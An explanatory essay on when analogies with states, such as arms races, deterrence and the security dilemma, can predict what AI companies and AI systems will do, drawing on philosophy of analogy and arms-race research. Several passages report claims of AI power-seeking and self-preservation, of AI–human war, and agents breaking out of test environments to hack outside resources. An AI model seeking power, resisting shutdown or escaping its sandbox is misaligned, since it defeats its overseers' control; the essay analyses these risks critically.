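# When historical analogies with states support predictions about AI developers and AI systems

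## What is being compared, and what the comparison is meant to predict

People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from the history of states. They expect AI companies to race as Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, or governments to hold one another in check over AI as the nuclear powers did. Some also expect AI systems themselves to seek power or fight humans for the same reasons that states seek power or go to war. These forecasts all rest on historical analogy, the inference that a present case will go as a past one did because the two are alike in some respects.

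AI developers and AI systems are easy to confuse. An AI developer is an organisation of people that trains advanced AI models, whether a company such as OpenAI or a government project. An AI system is software, made up of a trained model and the tools and instructions it uses to act.

### Ferguson's two races

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper by the historian Niall Ferguson, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. Ferguson's column *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026) lists the leading companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

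Ferguson uses the nuclear arms race as a model only for the US and Chinese governments. He compares their situation to the period between August 1945 and August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He likens the bomb to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in widely used software and links them into attacks. He estimates that China would lack an equivalent for at least six months. He therefore predicts that China may fear an American cyberattack on its weaker systems and move first, most plausibly by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of advanced chips. He thinks such a crisis is closer than most experts assume, and he recommends arms control, as in the 1970s.

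Yet between 1945 and 1949 the Soviet Union built its own bomb rather than striking first. Ferguson's forecast therefore depends as much on a difference between the two periods as on a similarity. He credits Harry Truman's government with a self-restraint that he does not find in Washington today. His remedy depends on another difference. The Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, whereas China, he argues, needs to discuss them now because it is behind. These differences are two ways in which the analogy is, in his words, "admittedly imperfect".

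He compares the companies with a different historical case, the American mafia of the 1950s and 1960s. In this analogy, five companies fight over a new market as the five families of *The Godfather* fought over narcotics, and a regulator could restrain the companies no better than the FBI restrained the mafia. On this model, the fighting ends when one family wins or the authorities break the families' hold, as prosecutors did in the trials of the mid-1980s.

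In the study of analogy, the past case is called the source and the present case it is used to reason about is called the target. Ferguson has two targets, the governments and the companies, and gives each its own source. One target can also take several sources. In October 2026 Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) reported on an essay in which Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt compare the same two powers with empires. They write that empires seldom fall to an outside enemy and more often exhaust themselves defending their possessions, as Britain did after 1945 under the debts of two world wars. Ferguson therefore drew two warnings about the same two governments in the same year, one of pre-emptive attack from the early Cold War and one of exhaustion from the history of empire. The warnings are compatible,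 but a forecaster would look for quite different signs of each, so the choice of source settles much of the forecast in advance.

### Four terms from the study of states

An arms race is a build-up of military power by rivals in which each side adds forces in response to the other. The standard example is the naval race between Britain and Germany in the years before the First World War. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every older one obsolete, including Britain's own. That gave Germany an opening to compete, and each country built new ships in response to the other. Two countries that enlarge their navies for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race. Scholars disagree about whether arms races lead to war.

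In international relations, anarchy means that there is no authority above the parties to protect them and enforce agreements. It does not imply chaos. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations declared Italy the aggressor and imposed partial sanctions, but Italy annexed the country the next year. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019), a formal treatment of power politics, distinguishes anarchy from a power vacuum, which has no structure at all. States can have a settled ranking of strong and weak and still be in anarchy.

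Under anarchy, even governments that don't want conquest can fall into a security dilemma, in which one party's efforts to become safer make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to surround Moscow with interceptors against incoming missiles. The interceptors did not threaten American cities, but American planners relied on their own missiles getting through, so they responded by putting several warheads on each one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that opposes an American race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), finds the same defensive motive among those who favour such a race. They want the United States to get there first so that no adversary gains a decisive military advantage, and they don't argue for expansion or hegemony.

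Deterrence means preventing an action by credibly threatening a response that would leave the actor worse off. The United States and the Soviet Union each refrained from a nuclear attack that the other could have answered with equal force. In 1953 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer likened them to "two scorpions in a bottle", a phrase that the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth applies to AI in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. Ferguson recalls Henry Kissinger's objection in 1957 that a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons was hard to find credible when carrying it out risked destroying everyone.

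During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear warheads while deterring each other from using them. The claim that "AI will go the way of nuclear weapons" is therefore too ambiguous to be a prediction. It could mean that rivals will build as fast as they can, or that they will hold back from a particular act for fear of retaliation, and evidence for the first does not support the second.

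### Four predictions

Once we ask who takes the place of the state, and what that party should then do, the comparison breaks up into four predictions.

| Prediction | In the place of states | Behaviour to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will race as states did | AI developers | Each speeds up because its rivals do, and none will slow down alone |
| Governments will deter one another over AI | Governments themselves, with AI in the place of warheads | Each holds back from a bid for dominance because rivals threaten to wreck it |
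| AI systems will compete for power | Individual AI systems | Each gathers resources and guards its own survival |
| AI systems and humans may fight | AI systems on one side, humanity on the other | Violence when the sides cannot agree on a settlement or trust it to last |

The most familiar claim is that developers will race. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) compared a military race with a corporate one. They expected similar pressures to lead armed forces to rush autonomous weapons into service and companies to put profit before safety. If the developer is a government project, the analogy compares one state with another, and only the technology differs. The analogy needs more support if the developer is a company, because the kind of actor differs too.

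James Lewis, in a commentary for the think tank CEPA, rejects the comparison on this ground. He argues that AI is a software tool, not a weapon, and that its development is largely a business competition among dozens of private firms. Observers of earlier arms races could count battleships or missiles, whereas the most reliable measures of success in AI are revenue and market share. The objection is strong against the company race and weaker against the race between governments. Ferguson cites press reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude, together with targeting software from the firm Palantir, in its 2026 operations against Iran. He suspects that the reports exaggerate what AI contributed, but he also expects them to frighten America's adversaries, and fear is enough to start a security dilemma between states. That fear does not show whether Anthropic and OpenAI regard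 each other as threats to their survival. The essays in the Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) question whether an arms race is the right description even of competition between the American and Chinese governments.

The prediction about deterrence concerns governments themselves. Some strategists expect that a state that saw a rival nearing a decisive lead in AI would threaten to sabotage the project by covertly degrading a model's training or physically damaging data centres. If the threat is credible, nobody tries to gain such a lead, though developers could still race one another. Kluth doubts that this restraint would be stable. He prefers nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can believably threaten to burn them both to death, but each can raise the risk of an accident and hope that the other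 gives way.

The prediction that AI systems will compete for power compares states with software instead of people. It is based on structural realism, which holds that states' situation under anarchy explains their competition for power more than their character or aims do. *The Foundations of Political Realism* quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who writes that realism "merely requires anarchy" and applies to political units of any kind, from empires and city-states to cults and gangs. He does not list software, but the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), presents his frameworks as general enough for people, corporations, states and AI systems. The textbook's web page on *Alignment*, the effort to make AI systems controllable and less hazardous, says that AI systems, like states, could aim at self-preservation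 where no higher authority is sure to protect them. For that to happen, the systems must really be in such a position and must care about surviving it.

The prediction that AI systems and humans may fight comes from a different part of the study of war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) notes that most conflicts do not end in war, because fighting destroys part of what the parties are fighting over. He uses the bargaining model of war from political science, which explains war as a failure to reach or keep a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. He treats AI systems and humanity as the two parties and argues that such failures are especially likely between them.

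Goldstein restricts the claim to systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically about what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and vastly stronger ones would have no need to bargain with humans. He does not require the systems to form a government, since they could fight like rebels in a civil war, but they would have to act together to some degree unless a single very powerful system acted alone. This is in tension with the prediction that AI systems will compete with one another for power, as wary states do. The two claims could both be true, since states form alliances, but anyone who asserts both needs to explain how rival systems would become allies.

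### Why evidence about developers is not evidence about systems

Writers move between these predictions quickly, often within a paragraph. In one sentence, Kluth applies Oppenheimer's scorpion analogy both to "companies (OpenAI and Anthropic, say)" and to the two superpowers. To support his picture of lost control, he cites AI agents that attack other computer systems on their own. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, opens with companies racing to build human-level AI and a few lines later describes AI systems and humans in strategic competition, like nations with incompatible goals. Salib and Goldstein connect the two by arguing that some of the resulting systems will probably pursue goals that humans do not want. This is a claim about machine learning, so evidence from naval history does not support it.

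Even proof that OpenAI and Anthropic race each other as Britain and Germany did would establish only a fact about managers, investors and release schedules. To conclude that a model will seek power, one would also have to show that haste cuts testing, that less testing lets more systems with unwanted goals through, and that power serves those goals. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues classed an AI race as a danger from the environment in which developers work and "rogue AIs" as a danger internal to the technology, while allowing that competition could push people to deploy unsafe systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, is stricter about the last step, from goals to power. Drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, it argues that nobody can show AI agents will seek power in a troubling way without substantial assumptions about what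 the agents are like and what motivates them. Some of those assumptions may concern the system's technical design, and none of them follow from rivalry between companies.

Inferring how developers behave from how their systems behave requires the same caution. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports that agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their test environments within a few months and hacked into outside resources on the internet. These incidents are evidence about the systems, but they don't show whether the three companies were racing, because a developer with no rival could have trained a model that did the same.

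Each of the four predictions requires the same steps in the same order: writing the analogy out as an argument, checking what happened in the historical case, testing whether the developers or systems in question meet the conditions that drove states, and comparing the prediction with what those developers or systems have done so far. Combining several analogies into a forecast comes only after these steps.

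## Writing the analogy out as an argument

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons are not always making a prediction, so we should first settle what the comparison is for. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. She searched scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and policy reports in English, then checked their reference lists. She left out works that did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations, so her sample consists largely of works by writers who thought they had found a usable lesson. It shows what they use the analogy for, but not how often their lessons turn out to be right.

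### Uses that don't need a close match

Critics of the nuclear analogy object, as Lewis does, that AI is software built by private firms, and they add that it is hard to monitor. Hatz replies that such differences matter most to someone who wants to copy a nuclear institution or treaty, and much less for three other uses of the analogy that she finds in the literature.

Some writers borrow concepts from historical cases. Stafford and colleagues, for example, modelled a race for a new technology by combining the security dilemma from nuclear arms races with the uncertainty and first-mover rewards of a patent race. They found that investment in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. That result depends on their model's assumptions, not on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

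Others draw warnings from history. After the Second World War, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works Hatz reviews, think the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they conclude that rivals won't regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A warning can also depend on a difference between the cases. Several authors considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, and decided it would not work because software is much harder to track.

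The analogy also widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and Hatz thinks such precedents make it easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI.

A prediction needs a stronger argument than a warning does. A warning can be useful if it makes a government check for a problem, even if the problem turns out to be absent. A forecast that AI companies will race is wrong if they don't. The old race between states is therefore a reason to expect a new one only if whatever made states race also affects the companies. The historical evidence is also limited. Hatz repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's caution that the early nuclear years are a single case, and Toby Ord's that history does not show what would have happened otherwise. She also finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race"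 as a description of AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is not a specific weapon, though they accept that there could be an arms race in its military uses.

### Why a list of similarities is not enough

The simplest argument from analogy has two premises: the source resembles the target in certain known ways, and the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target has this feature too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with a 1785 argument by the philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to conclude that they might have living creatures as well.

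Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences is a poor way to judge such an argument, because some of the similarities may not matter. According to Hatz, authors in the debate about AI and nuclear weapons typically justify the comparison by listing what the technologies share, such as their origin in scientific breakthroughs and their mix of civilian and military uses. They then list the differences that limit it. Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy* that people tend to recall past cases that look like the present one on the surface, so a list of similarities can grow long before anyone has checked whether they matter.

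Many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion, and some count against it. Scientists have found microbes in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is very cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But ancient Mars was probably better for life, because freezing temperatures hinder it. The heads of rival AI companies may likewise fear a catastrophe, as the leaders of nuclear powers did, but that fear is a reason to slow down, so this similarity isn't a reason to expect a race.

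### Hesse and Bartha on the causal link

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse published a stricter test for analogies in science. It requires observable similarities between the two cases and, in the case being reasoned from, a causal link between the shared features and the outcome. For example, the Earth rotates and has life, but another planet's rotation is no reason to expect life there unless rotation helps to produce life.

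Hesse added that the argument fails if an essential part of the source is known to be missing from the target. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid because it flows from hotter places to colder ones. They later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The theory of fluid flow depends on conservation, so by Hesse's standard the analogy was no longer acceptable.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thinks these requirements are on the right track but too strict. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. He predicted that lightning, like laboratory electricity, would be attracted to pointed metal. He knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties with this attraction, but they went together so regularly that the prediction was reasonable. A forecaster who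 reasons from a single arms race has no such regularity and so has to find the cause.

Bartha's own test has two parts. The person drawing the analogy must state what connects the shared features to the outcome in the source, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. His example starts from the fact that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. By analogy, we might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges add up to the same length.

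To assess the guess, we start with the proof for rectangles. If the perimeter is fixed, the sides x and y add up to a constant c, so the area is x(c − x). Calculus shows that this is largest when x = c/2, which makes the sides equal. The proof uses a formula for area, a fixed total length and a method for finding a maximum. The counterparts for boxes are a formula for volume, a fixed total and a method for maximising a function of two variables. Boxes and rectangles differ in many other ways, but none of them affects the proof, so the guess is worth pursuing.

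There are no proofs in history, so the forecaster has to give a causal account instead. Bartha calls the features on which the account depends its critical factors. At least one of them must be known to be present in the target, and none may be known to be absent. These conditions are easy to meet, and an argument that meets them shows only that its conclusion is, in Bartha's phrase, "worthy of investigation". It may give us a good reason to investigate whether AI companies will race without showing how likely they are to do so.

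### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of science, denies that any general form separates good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he collects arguments that had the right form but false conclusions. Dark areas on the moon look like seas but hold no water, and whales look like fish but have no gills. Philosophers can add rules to exclude such cases, but he expects that part of the judgement will always depend on intuition.

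Norton argues that an analogy is good only if a particular fact true of both cases, which he calls the "fact of analogy", supports the inference. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the bright area, as sunlit peaks do at dawn on Earth. He concluded that the moon had mountains and calculated that the highest rose four miles. On Norton's reading, this argument relied mainly on the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places, and little on the moon's general resemblance to the Earth. Galileo could equally have used the example of someone turning towards a lantern in a dark room, since the light catches the tip of the nose before the rest of it.

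An analogy can also be good for one prediction and bad for another. In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid, which surface tension holds together. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later listed the similarities and differences, but they tested the comparison by checking its predictions against experiments rather than by weighing one list against the other. The predicted energy levels were too far apart. The prediction of when a nucleus becomes unstable enough to split was much better. The predicted limit is where the square of the number of protons, divided by the total number of protons and neutrons, reaches 42.2. Uranium-238, which physicists knew to be prone to splitting, is close to that limit at about 35.5. Similarly, a Cold War analogy could support good predictions about racing in AI and bad ones about deterrence, or the reverse.

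### Bartha's reply, and what the dispute changes

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule. He compares Norton's account to a pattern of argument in Aristotle, whose example also concerned states. The Thebans' war against their neighbours, the Phocians, was bad for the Thebans. Aristotle infers from this that fighting one's neighbours is bad, and then, because Thebes is a neighbour of Athens, that it would be bad for Athens to fight Thebes.

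Bartha objects that people often discover the general claim only at the end of an inquiry, so they can't have been reasoning from it at the start. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, and some suspected that atoms vibrate like tuning forks. If so, the frequencies should form whole-number ratios, so they looked for such ratios. The idea turned out to be wrong, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to pursue until the evidence went against it, whereas on Norton's account it never had any support.

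Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepts that consequence. He grants that guidelines like Bartha's could be useful in practice, and that scientists may identify the shared fact only at the end. He is asking what makes an inference good, however people arrive at it. If the shared fact is false, he calls the inference an "inductive fallacy". Hydrogen's light comes from quantum jumps inside the atom, so in his view the comparison with tuning forks gave the prediction no real support.

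The dispute affects how much a forecaster may claim before the facts about the target are known. Suppose a forecaster has stated why states raced, found some of the same causes among AI companies, and found none of them to be absent. Under Bartha's standard, the forecaster can already call a race a serious possibility, but under Norton's, the forecast is warranted only if the companies share what drove the states. More details about the 1950s can clarify what drove the states, but only evidence about the companies can show whether they share it.

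On Norton's view, once there is good evidence that the same cause is at work in the companies, their resemblance to Cold War states adds little support for a prediction. History still helps by suggesting which causes to look for and showing what they have led to before. A sensible approach is to use Bartha's test to decide which analogies to investigate and Norton's to decide when to rely on one.

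### A worked example

The table sets out the parts of the argument that states raced for warheads, so AI companies will race. The source column gives a common account of the nuclear race.

| | Source: the United States and the Soviet Union | Target: AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | A few leading rivals; a powerful technology born of scientific breakthroughs; a risk of catastrophe | The same |
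| Differences | Governments in control; physical weapons; a military purpose | Private firms in control; software; uses across the economy |
| Causal link | Each government feared that falling behind would expose it to attack or coercion, with no higher authority to protect it | *Usually left empty* |
| Outcome | Each built more warheads because the other did | Each speeds up because its rivals do (predicted) |

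People who defend the comparison by listing similarities fill in the top row, and critics who list differences fill in the row below. Neither list explains why a company would have to respond to a rival as the Soviet Union did. Some writers do offer an explanation, such as the pressure to put profit before safety that Hendrycks and colleagues described, but this cause differs from the one in the source column.

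The obvious way to fill the empty cell is to copy the entry beside it. The claim would then be that a company that falls behind fears for its survival and has nobody able to protect it. This is specific enough to check, and it shows which differences are relevant. Companies operate under governments and courts, which might remove or weaken that fear. The fact that AI is software would not by itself remove it, since a government could fear a rival's software as much as its missiles.

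One could instead write that the first company to reach a new capability captures most of the market. If so, companies might well race, but the nuclear case would provide little support for the forecast, because the superpowers didn't build warheads to gain market share. A patent race would be a better source for the analogy.

What we should expect to end the race also depends on which cause we assume. Rivals who build out of fear may slow down if each can verify that the other has done so, while rivals who build for profit may see a competitor's restraint as a chance to take its customers. Two people could therefore agree that AI companies will race but disagree about whether an inspection agreement would stop them.

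### Five conditions for a prediction

These tests suggest five conditions that an analogy with states should meet before we rely on it to predict what AI developers or AI systems will do.

1. The account of the source is accurate. The past outcome must have happened, and in the way that the argument requires. Two growing stockpiles, for example, are not yet an arms race.

2. The argument states a mechanism, meaning the cause that produced the outcome and how it did so. This can be hard to settle even for a well-studied event. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan to suspicion of American dominance, while Zaidi and Dafoe's account of the plan's failure includes secrecy, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics. Someone who wanted to know whether an AI agreement would fail in the same way would have to look for different things depending on which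 account is right.

3. The mechanism is present in the target. The evidence has to come from the developers or systems themselves. This is stricter than Bartha's test, which allows some of the critical factors to be unknown, because a forecast claims more than that a possibility deserves study.

4. No difference disables the mechanism. The differences that count are those that would prevent the cause from operating or cancel its effect. Others can be ignored, however striking they are.

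5. The prediction could fail. "AI companies will race" fits almost any series of product launches. "When one company brings forward a release, its main rivals will cut their own testing within six months" could turn out to be false. The comparison between atoms and tuning forks had this virtue even though it was mistaken, because it told physicists to look for whole-number ratios.

An analogy that fails the third or fourth condition can still provide a concept or a warning. Its failure also doesn't show that the prediction is false, since AI companies could race for reasons no state ever had.

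## Checking what past arms races show

People who reason from past arms races to AI usually assume that hostile rivals race. Those who use the comparison as a warning often add that races end in war. A forecaster should check both assumptions against the record, because the analogy can't be stronger than the evidence from past races. Scholars have spent decades testing whether races end in war, and much less time testing whether hostile rivals race.

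### Richardson's model

The best-known model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets it out as two equations for countries A and B, whose stocks of arms are x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which A's stock changes. A adds arms in proportion to B's stock, at rate k, because it feels threatened. A's own stock slows this buildup in proportion to its size, at rate a, because arms are a burden. The constant g stands for a grievance that would lead A to arm even if B had no weapons. The second equation describes B in the same way.

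Suppose the two countries are identical, with a burden of 0.5, a reaction of 0.3 and a grievance of 1. If both hold a stock of x, each adds 0.3x − 0.5x + 1 a year. At a stock of 2, each adds 0.6 a year, and at a stock of 10, each cuts 1 a year. Both stocks settle at 1/(0.5 − 0.3) = 5, where the yearly addition is zero.

If the reaction is 0.6 instead, with the same grievance and burden, each country adds 0.1x + 1 a year. That is 1.5 at a stock of 5, 2 at a stock of 10 and 3 at a stock of 20, so growth speeds up and never stops. The same kind of rivalry can therefore settle or grow without limit, depending on whether the reaction is stronger than the burden. (When the countries differ, arms settle if ab is greater than kl.) With a reaction of 0.45, arms would still settle, but only at a stock of 20, so a long build-up doesn't prove that a race will never stop.

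Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable alone. In the example, if three identical countries each react at 0.3 to each of the other two, each country's total reaction is 0.6, and arms grow without limit instead of settling at 5 as they would between two rivals. Someone who reasons from two superpowers to five AI companies therefore can't assume that the group will behave as the pair did.

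Richardson's model is better at showing what could happen than at predicting what will. He said that its equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth he found as support. But Smith points out that spending could follow the same curve because of pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry with political influence, or because both sides were responding to a third party. Most surveys of later attempts to fit the equations to data report only limited evidence for them. India and Pakistan seemed to follow the pattern from 1962 to 1997, but it appears to have stopped holding at about the time both became nuclear powers.

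Even a runaway arms race does not have to end in war. A critic told Richardson that bankruptcy seemed a more natural result of endless spending. Richardson replied that no state was known to have gone bankrupt from an arms race. The political scientist Paul Diehl says in *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War* that this is still true. But Richardson never specified at what point in a build-up war should break out. He also observed that historians mentioned arms races for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he thought they might have missed some.

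### Do arms races lead to war?

Most statistical studies start from disputes in which states threatened or used force. They compare how often these disputes became wars when the two sides had been in an arms race and when they had not.

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported a strong link between arms races and war. For each of 99 disputes, he estimated how fast each side had been expanding its forces and multiplied the two rates, so the result was high only if both were arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race and only 3 of the other 71. Wallace presented this finding as relevant to the debate over SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

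Critics disputed both his definition of a race and his choice of cases. His index multiplied two growth rates, so a one-sided build-up could count as a race if one side armed very fast and the other slowly. Other researchers also could not reproduce the index. He split the world wars into pairs of enemies and counted each pair separately, and these pairs made up most of his evidence. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was already under way.

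Diehl recoded the data in 1983, looking for build-ups by both sides before serious disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970. War followed 3 of the 13 disputes that came after an arms race and 9 of the 73 that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. About three quarters of the wars had no arms race before them.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the disagreement by combining the competing measures of an arms race with the competing lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between races and war whichever measure and list she used, and leaving out the controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had both recorded as ending without war were between countries that fought each other within five years of the dispute.

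The table compares their main counts. Sample's figures come from one of her tests, in which she applied Diehl's measure of a race to a larger set of major-power disputes.

| Study | Disputes | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

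Sample found about the same rate of war after arms races as Diehl did. Her result is clearer because she had three times as many disputes, and because a smaller share of her disputes without a race became wars. A dispute was about twenty times as likely to become a war after a race as without one in Wallace's data, and about three times as likely in Sample's, where most disputes that followed a race still ended without war.

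All three studies look only at disputes, so they leave out any arms race that deterred a rival from starting one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed this by identifying arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, and found no sign that races deterred either.

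This still leaves open whether the race causes the war, since two hostile countries may arm and fight because of the same quarrel over territory. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to account for hostility by modelling the outbreak of disputes separately from their growth into wars, and the association between races and war remained. In 2020 Diehl described a growing consensus that races are dangerous in some circumstances, but said scholars still disagreed about whether they cause wars or are only a symptom.

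This is difficult partly because spending figures don't record motives. Nioutsikos, who studies Greece's rivalry with Turkey and with the Ottoman Empire before it, argues that two simultaneous build-ups become an arms race mainly because of the motives behind them. Researchers can measure the build-ups much more easily than the motives.

### When arming is a sound response

The political scientist Charles Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether arming is the best way for a state to protect itself. When the state's situation calls for a build-up, arming is its best policy, even if war may result. Glaser uses the term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that fits the situation poorly and so makes the state less secure, and he thinks the races that result make war unnecessarily likely.

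He also describes situations in which a state that wants only security may be wise to arm. Attack may be easier than defence, the state may be declining while a rival rises, or a new technology may have made obsolete the weapons in which the state led, as happened with Britain's older battleships after 1906.

The effect of an arms build-up depends largely on what the rival wants. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, partly by building up one's own forces. Against an insecure state, the same build-up can set off a security dilemma.

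This complicates the statistics, because a dangerous situation can both justify arming and lead to war. In that case, the race might have prevented something worse. If states raced because their situation required it, we should expect AI developers in a similar situation to race too. If states raced by mistake, the prediction depends on whether developers are likely to make the same mistake.

### A naval race that slackened

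The naval race between Britain and Germany fits Richardson's model well for some years. Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest combined, which Smith gives as an example of one side arming in response to another. Germany passed a law in 1898 to build a large battle fleet. After Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany increased construction to four large warships a year. In 1909, a scare over German construction led Britain to order eight in a single year.

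The race slowed before the war. In 1912 and 1913 Germany gave priority to its army, which had to face France and Russia, and started building fewer large warships each year. By 1913 Admiral Tirpitz, who had designed the German programme, was willing to accept a ratio of sixteen British battleships to ten German ones. The two governments never signed a treaty to limit their fleets, unlike the naval powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty after the war. In Richardson's terms, the burden had begun to outweigh the reaction. But his two-country version omits an important reason for the change, Germany's rivalry with other countries on land.

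The First World War grew out of a crisis in the Balkans, when the naval race between Britain and Germany had already cooled but the two alliances' total military spending was still rising. Someone counting British and German battleships could therefore say that the race slackened without a war between the two countries, at least until other events brought one. But adding up each alliance's spending, as Richardson did, would show an arms race that accelerated into war. Diehl criticises adding allies together because it hides the decisions of individual states. He also notes that even sceptics about the link between arms races and war agree that an arms race preceded the First World War.

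### Two races against rivals who weren't racing

A government can also speed up because it is wrong about its rival. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two such cases, drawing mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who worked on American nuclear war plans.

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After German scientists became the first to split a heavy atom, he feared that Hitler would get the bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project took up 0.4 per cent of American national income in its peak year.

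Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in June 1942. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Most of the American effort therefore came after the competitor it feared had dropped out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to do so, and the project continued.

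The second case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite. An official study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred such missiles by 1961 and thousands later in the decade. Ellsberg worked on the problem at RAND, a research organisation that advised the military. He and a colleague didn't join its generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect the money.

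In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four intercontinental missiles, against about forty American ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States didn't slow its programme after learning this. Belfield thinks the American sprint plausibly brought the stockpiling of these missiles forward by about five years, the time it took the Soviets to begin their own build-up. The sprint was one-sided at first, but the false belief behind it may have helped to start an arms race.

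Belfield worries that AI researchers could repeat the error. They might become convinced that a reckless rival was close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and support a sprint to get there first. If the rival wasn't sprinting, they would only have brought the dangers forward. He advises them to look for evidence of a rival effort, such as its use of computing power or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. He also warns against relying on claims that outsiders can't examine. The US Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, but their dissent was sidelined, and the estimate that disproved the gap was classified above top secret.

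*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on the same two cases, adds a reason this may be harder with AI. It cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on matching abilities that don't exist.

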